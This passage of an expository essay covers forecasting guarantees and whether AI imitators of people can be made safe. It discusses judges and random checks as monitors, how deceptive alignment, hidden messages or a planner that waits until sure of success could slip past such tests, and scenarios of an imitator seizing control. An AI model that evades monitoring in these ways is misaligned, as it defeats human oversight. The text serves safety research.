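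Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, study what a forecast needs so that every user in some class does nearly as well as with the best rule from a given list, including rules that use other information. They call such a forecaster an omnipredictor. As in outcome indistinguishability, they compare the real world with one simulated from the forecasts. In the simulated world, nobody can do better than by following the forecasts. The real world has to resemble the simulated one in two respects. Decision indistinguishability means that a user who follows the forecasts has nearly the same average loss in both worlds. Hypothesis indistinguishability means that each rule on the list also has nearly the same average loss in both. If every difference is at most $\varepsilon$, then

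$$\begin{aligned}\text{real loss from following the forecasts}&\le \text{simulated loss from following the forecasts}+\varepsilon\\ &\le \text{simulated loss of the rule}+\varepsilon\\ &\le \text{real loss of the rule}+2\varepsilon .\end{aligned}$$

Calibration ensures decision indistinguishability, and in the example clinic A's loss from following the forecasts is 130 in both worlds. The loss of the rule that also treats patients with chills differs between the worlds. It is 92.5 in the real world but 142.5 in the simulated one, where only 10 of those 100 patients are infected. This difference means that the rule can beat the forecasts by at most 50 in the real world, and it actually beats them by 37.5.

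To remove the difference, the forecasts for group 1 should be 50 percent for patients with chills and 2 percent for the others. Clinic A then treats everyone with chills and everyone in group 2, while clinic B treats only those with chills. Both do as well as the best rule that uses chills, although the program isn't given their losses. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for rules that choose between two actions, this guarantee holds for any bounded loss if the forecasts are calibrated overall and right on average among the patients each rule would treat.

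These conditions take less computation to achieve than multicalibration. The amount depends mainly on how many times the forecaster has to search for a group with wrong forecasts. If each search finds an error of at least 0.1 and the target accuracy is also 0.1, the known bounds are on the order of 100 searches for these conditions and a million for multicalibration. In preliminary experiments, the forecasts matched and sometimes beat linear predictors trained separately for each loss.

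Gopalan and colleagues assume a fixed population, but each of their conditions is an average forecast error weighted by a function of context and forecast, so the betting algorithm of Collina and colleagues can enforce the conditions on any sequence. For 100 clinics with 1,000 rules each, the algorithm needs about 200,000 tests, counting the negative of each test. Over a million patients, the expected error per test is at most 0.005, so each clinic's average loss is at most 0.01 above that of the best of its 1,000 rules.

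### What the user is protected against

The betting algorithm uses no medical knowledge. A clinic that follows it is protected against doing much worse than it would have with any one of the 1,000 rules on the same patients. If all 1,000 rules are poor, the forecasts may be poor too. An allowance of 0.01 per patient adds up to 10,000 over a million patients, which could mean 10,000 untreated infections in one small group that no rule singles out.

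The comparison also assumes that the outcomes would have been the same under the other rule. This is reasonable when the outcome is an infection the patient already has, but not when it is death. If doctors have always treated patients with chills, few of those patients may have died, and a calibrated forecast of their risk will be low. A clinic that stops treating them because the forecast is low will change the outcomes on which the forecast depends. Gopalan and colleagues mention later work that extends their approach to forecasts that influence outcomes.

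## Is passing tests enough to make an imitator of a person safe?

A clinic that follows tested forecasts can tolerate an average loss of 0.01 per patient, but an imitator that answers a person's email, pays their bills and runs programs on their computer can do lasting damage with a few bad actions in a million. Some AI safety researchers have nevertheless argued that an imitator would be safe if nobody could tell its behaviour from the person's. They reasoned that people almost never do catastrophic things, so a catastrophic action would reveal the imitator.

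### Training an imitator against a judge

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano turned this idea into a training game in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A person and an AI imitator both perform a task, and a second AI system, the judge, guesses whose work is whose. The imitator's score depends only on whether the judge guesses wrong, so it gains nothing from any effect on the world. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. If the judge can recognise a catastrophic action, it will attribute the action to the imitator, because the person would hardly ever take one. Training then steers the imitator away from such actions, and the system can also reject any action that the judge attributes to the imitator.

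The judge corresponds to a class of tests. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares the game with a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, whose judge can use only weighted sums of a fixed list of features, such as the score in a video game. Their imitator matches the person's average on every feature. A judge that trains only against the imitator's latest strategy can cycle through the same strategies, so Christiano suggests methods like multiplicative weights. The bettor in Collina and colleagues' algorithm also uses multiplicative weights to divide his stake.

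An imitator may be unable to do everything the person does. Suppose the person sometimes collects a star in the video game and the imitator can't learn to. The judge may settle on the rule that whoever collects a star is human, and an imitator that keeps trying for stars may score poorly. Christiano proposes that the person stop collecting stars and play in a way the imitator can copy.

Christiano's judge and ordinary training on log loss have different strengths. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of people who always hand in a solved Sudoku. A judge can check whether the imitator's Sudoku is solved, whereas log loss doesn't show whether the model is failing outright. Doing well on log loss can also take more ability than passing a judge, because some texts are easy to write and check but very hard to predict. Cao and Vempala's numbers followed by their prime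 factors are one example. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives another, a hash (a scrambled code computed from a message) followed by the message. Training on log loss therefore rewards abilities that the writers lack, which is a point in favour of the judge for anyone worried about imitators becoming more capable than the people they copy.

### Would a judge notice a plan that no person would follow?

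Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, doubts that imitation avoids the dangers of goal-directed AI. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions should learn something close to their planning, but probably not an exact copy. A person might plan only a few steps ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn the planning without the limit. A planner without limits may seek money or control, since these help with almost any goal. Krueger also offers two replies to this argument, that the model's mistakes might be small enough to be harmless and that designers might be able to choose models that can't plan.

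A commenter under the post answered with a hypothetical person who could take over the AI laboratory by force but never does. Even a simple judge could tell that this person probably wouldn't do so in a new situation either, so an imitator that did would be easy to distinguish. The commenter conceded that there might be subtler ways of taking control, and that the argument depends on the judge being right about situations outside the training data. Krueger replied that he didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal judge in time, and that he was concerned with the imitators people would actually build in the coming decades.

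Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI trained to imitate people probably would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. An imitator that did both would be a terrible imitation, and training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from people. They also answer six counterarguments. They interpret one of these, from Krueger, as saying that a model that prefers simple explanations might learn the rule "achieve this goal" from examples of "achieve this goal as a human would", because the first rule is simpler.

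One reply is that the model has to explain the whole record. Even people who agonise for hours over a paper's wording don't first seize all available resources to make sure it succeeds. A model that treated most of the record as human behaviour and a few special cases as optimal planning would be more complicated than one that treated all of it as human behaviour.

Krueger called an earlier version of this argument very good, but wasn't sure it applied to neural networks. A Bayesian predictor compares all its models at every step. A network may instead learn in leaps, learning first that people plan and only later that they plan over short periods and with many restrictions. The network could be dangerous between those two leaps.

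How much the record helps depends on whether the dangerous planner would have behaved differently from the person in ordinary situations. Suppose the planner would have given a probability of 1 percent to the person's short, lazy reply to an email, and a humanlike model gives it 50 percent. Each such email shifts the odds toward the humanlike model by a factor of 50, and ten shift them by about $10^{17}$. But a planner that waits until it is sure to succeed would write the same emails as the person, so the odds would not change. Cohen and Hutter argue that this kind of planner is more complicated than a humanlike model, and that training would wear away any part of the network that only waits to act. Krueger's dangerous window is a smaller worry if developers let the model act only after training, although the network may still lack some of a person's restrictions when training ends.

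Cohen and Hutter do not extend their reassurance to systems that developers train by reinforcement learning to pursue long-term goals. Developers often try to keep such a system close to an imitator by penalising its KL divergence from the imitator's predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this does not reliably prevent bad behaviour when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor. The penalty may be too weak partly because even a very unlikely action adds little to the divergence. Doing something for certain that the imitator would do with probability $q$ adds $\ln(1/q)$ nats, so a system allowed 10 nats can take one action that the imitator would take only about once in 22,000 times. The increase is the same whether the action is harmless or catastrophic.

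### Room for a thousand bad actions

An average gap of 0.001 over a million actions would allow the imitator to take 1,000 more harmful actions than the person. For a harm that somebody can name in advance, such as emailing a client's bank details to a stranger, a separate yes-or-no forecaster gives a much better guarantee.

Let $y_t$ be 1 if the person commits the harm in round $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the forecast. The forecaster uses defensive forecasting with a constant test, which gives every round the same weight and so compares the number of harms predicted with the number that occurred. The method guarantees

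$$\Big(\sum_t (y_t-p_t)\Big)^2\;\le\;k\sum_t (y_t-p_t)^2 ,$$

where $k$ is 1 if there are no other tests and 2 if the forecaster also uses the kernel that compares similar forecasts. Perdomo and Recht replace each square on the right by 1, its largest possible value, which gives the usual limit of $\sqrt{kT}$ on the total error over $T$ rounds. For rare harms this throws away most of the guarantee. If the person never commits the harm, every $y_t$ is 0. Write $P$ for the sum of the forecasts. Since $p_t^2\le p_t$,

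$$P^2\;\le\;k\sum_t p_t^2\;\le\;kP, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P\le k .$$

The forecasts add up to at most 2 over a million rounds, or over a billion.

To use this, the imitator compares its own probability of committing the harm with $p_t$. If its probability is higher, it lets through only the share of harmful actions that brings its probability down to $p_t$, and asks the person about the rest. The expected number of harms it commits on its own is then at most $k$.

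In the simplest case, the forecaster achieves this by predicting a probability of 0 until the harm first occurs. If the constant test is the only one, the forecaster then predicts 100 percent in the next round to make up for having predicted too little, so an imitator that followed it would immediately repeat the person's lapse. With tests that also use the context, the forecaster can spread the correction over situations like the one in which the harm occurred.

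The same inequality covers acts that are usually harmful but occasionally right, such as deleting a client's files. If the person does this $N$ times, the right side is at most $k(P+N)$, and solving for $P$ gives

$$P\;\le\;N+k+\sqrt{2kN} .$$

If there are ten deletions in a million rounds and $k=2$, the forecasts add up to at most about 18. The usual bound would allow a total of more than 1,400.

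An expected count of 2 is not reassuring if a single occurrence would be a disaster. When a program can recognise such an action before it happens, designers should block it and ask the person. The forecaster is more useful for actions the person sometimes has good reason to take, where a ban would be wrong and the concern is how often they happen.

### Harms that nobody listed

Listing harms works for actions that a program can recognise, like sending a file or making a payment. Misleading a client is harder to test for, and some harms consist of steps that look normal one at a time. For example, an imitator that sends 900 euros a day to the wrong account may pass every test of single payments. The list can include weekly or monthly totals, but each addition guards only against a harm that somebody has thought of. A hundred harms, each with its own forecaster and $k=2$, allow 200 harmful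 actions in total.

The record also covers only situations that the person has faced. Suppose the person has never had the password to the company's main database, and the imitator finds it in an old email. The person's record contains no deleted databases only because they never had the opportunity to delete one. A forecaster with only the constant test at least errs on the safe side here, since it ignores the context and keeps predicting 0. A forecaster that uses features of the context need not predict 0, and neither forecaster covers what else the imitator might do with the password.

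Critics of Cohen and Hutter make a similar point about people in general. Nobody has ever had the power to dominate the rest of humanity, so we have no data on what people would do with it, and some might well use it. An imitator that perfectly copied such a person would pass every test and still be dangerous. Defenders reply that very few people would want extinction, and that a single imitator is unlikely to gain so much power suddenly while many others exist. This reply depends on how AI spreads through the economy, which we can't determine by testing the imitator's behaviour.

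### Looking inside the imitator

A judge who sees only the imitator's output can miss something hidden in it. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives an example in which a person makes photos of cat drawings, and the imitator makes equally good ones with hidden messages. If the judge can't detect the messages, including them doesn't lower the imitator's score. Log loss doesn't have this problem, because it scores the probability the model gave the person's own picture, and hiding messages in other pictures doesn't raise that probability.

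The commenter who defended imitation against Krueger suggested giving the judge access to the imitator's internal states. If the judge is at least as capable as the imitator, noticing a harmful plan should be no harder than inventing it. This sounds like the highest of the four levels of access that Dwork and colleagues define, in which tests may read the predictor's code.

Such tests help less than they seem to, however, because every test compares real and simulated outcomes in the same context. If the context includes a record of the network's internal activity, any part of the score that depends only on that activity is the same for the real and simulated outcomes, so it cancels. The test can use the activity to find rounds where the forecast is wrong, but it can't penalise a plan as long as the outcomes match. To reject an imitator for the plan itself, someone has to inspect the network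 and recognise the plan, and the indistinguishability theorems don't show that anyone can do this.

Researchers also disagree about whether an imitator would have a plan for tests to find. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility they called deceptive alignment, in which part of a network might have its own goal and predict well during training only to avoid being changed, so that it could pursue the goal later. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this would arise in an imitator, for two reasons. First, training gives that part of the network no evidence that its output affects anything beyond the current prediction. Second, its only useful work during training would be to approve the prediction that another part had computed. A constant could do that equally well, so training should gradually replace the scheming part or put it to better use.

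Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive and that some network designs complicate it. They also report no experiments. They reply more convincingly to a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a model able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. They accept this, but point out that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. If the model works out how a person would buy computers, it does so to predict that person's next email, and it won't send the other emails in the plan unless the person would.

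### When the person stops answering

Online guarantees depend on observing the person's real action after each prediction. Once developers stop collecting these actions and release a fixed model, nothing corrects its mistakes. An attacker who finds a request that makes the model reveal a customer's address can repeat it and succeed every time. A forecaster that learned after each round that the person would have refused would soon stop revealing the address.

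A good result before release doesn't remove the risk, because an online bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Farina and Perdomo's bound for a million words allows a total gap of 4,000. If the gap is only 100 after half a million words of testing, most of the 4,000 could still occur in the second half. Developers can instead use the test period to have a second system search repeatedly for requests on which the fixed model misbehaves. Most of its attempts can fail, since one success exposes the problem. But if it never succeeds, it may just be bad at finding this model's particular weakness.

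Another remedy is to keep consulting the person. In Christiano's scheme, the imitator usually acts on its own, but on some rounds the system pauses before carrying out the action and asks the person what to do, without showing them the imitator's choice. The judge then tries to tell the two choices apart. If the system picks these rounds at random after the imitator has chosen, the imitator can't behave well only on the rounds that are checked.

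Random checks also extend the guarantee for named harms. Suppose the system checks a random share $\gamma$ of the rounds, and the person never chooses the harm in any of them. The forecaster learns only from these rounds, so its forecasts in them add up to at most $k$. Because the rounds are chosen without regard to the forecasts, the checked rounds contain on average a share $\gamma$ of the total forecast. The forecasts for all rounds therefore add up to at most $k/\gamma$ on average. If the system checks one round in a hundred and $k=2$, the bound is 200 harms, however many rounds there are. This requires asking the person about 10,000 questions per million rounds. Unlike the guarantee for the person's own record, this one covers situations that the imitator has brought about.

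Cohen and colleagues' imitator instead asks for help when its plausible models of the person disagree, which concentrates its questions in unfamiliar situations. It keeps learning for as long as it runs, with no separate period of use after training. Cohen and colleagues also describe others' experiments, in which imitators asked for help when they expected to make an error or when several copies disagreed. These imitators needed few demonstrations and made few serious mistakes, but all of them worked in environments that restart after a failure.

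### Cheap mistakes and irreversible ones

Random checks are much more likely to catch repeated harmful behavior than a single harmful action. If one round in a hundred is checked at random, an imitator that does something harmful in 500 rounds has less than a 1 percent chance of going undetected, compared with 99 percent for one that does so only once.

Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* explains when this is acceptable. Stakes are low if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. In particular, AI systems must not be able to corrupt their own training or seize resources before people can retrain them. Christiano then asks for a total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, of at most order

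$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T},$$

where $\rho$ is now the most that one decision can cost, $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. Suppose a decision costs at most 10 euros and there are a million of them. If retraining follows every decision, the bound is 10,000 euros, ignoring constants, or one cent per decision. If 1,000 copies of the system act before anybody can correct them, it is 10 million euros, which is as much as the system could lose by getting everything wrong. For a billion decisions, the same delay would limit the loss to about 3 percent of the worst case.

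The proof of this bound covers simple training problems, those with convex losses, but not the training of neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for networks because experiments so far fit the theory. Whatever the training method, the bound is useless if one decision can cost billions or prevent retraining.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study irreversible errors. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the overall chance of avoiding it. An average loss of 0.001 per round over a million rounds would normally count as excellent, but here the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be $0.999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $10^{-435}$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk, compared with a human mentor whom the agent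 can ask, to shrink towards zero as the planned number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds that the same can hold for a sum of losses, which measures total irreversible damage.

In general, an agent can't be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe unless it keeps asking its mentor what to do. For any method that asks in a vanishing share of rounds, some environment makes catastrophe almost certain, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. A guarantee becomes possible under two conditions. The mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, and the mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class that can be learned in the ordinary online setting with a limited number of mistakes, even against an adversary. The agent's total extra risk and its rate of asking can then both go to zero. The agent never needs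 to see a catastrophe or know how risky each action was, because it learns only from what the mentor does.

Even a simple rule such as "treat the patient if the reading is above some cut-off" fails the second condition, since an adversary can keep choosing readings between the known cases. Plaut and colleagues can handle this rule if the readings contain some randomness. As with realizability, it is doubtful whether any known class contains the way a real person acts. The theorem also assumes a mentor who always does the same thing in the same situation.

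A test with a tolerance of 0.004 can't detect a single catastrophic action in a million rounds, such as transferring a company's entire balance to a stranger, because that action changes the average by at most one millionth. The forecaster for named harms limits the expected number of such transfers if someone has put them on the list. The event bound of Cohen and colleagues needs no list and limits the probability of any event that the person would have been sufficiently unlikely to cause, including multi-step harms and histories that only the imitator would have reached. However, it requires the person to be one of the imitator's models, and in their travel agency example it was informative only for events that the employee would essentially never cause.

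Designers can also make more mistakes reversible. If the bank holds every large transfer for a day and tells the person about it, the person can cancel a bad one with a phone call, and the imitator can learn from the correction. Christiano warns that low stakes are not enough if people can't understand what the system is doing, because things can also go wrong through thousands of small steps that nobody recognises as harmful.
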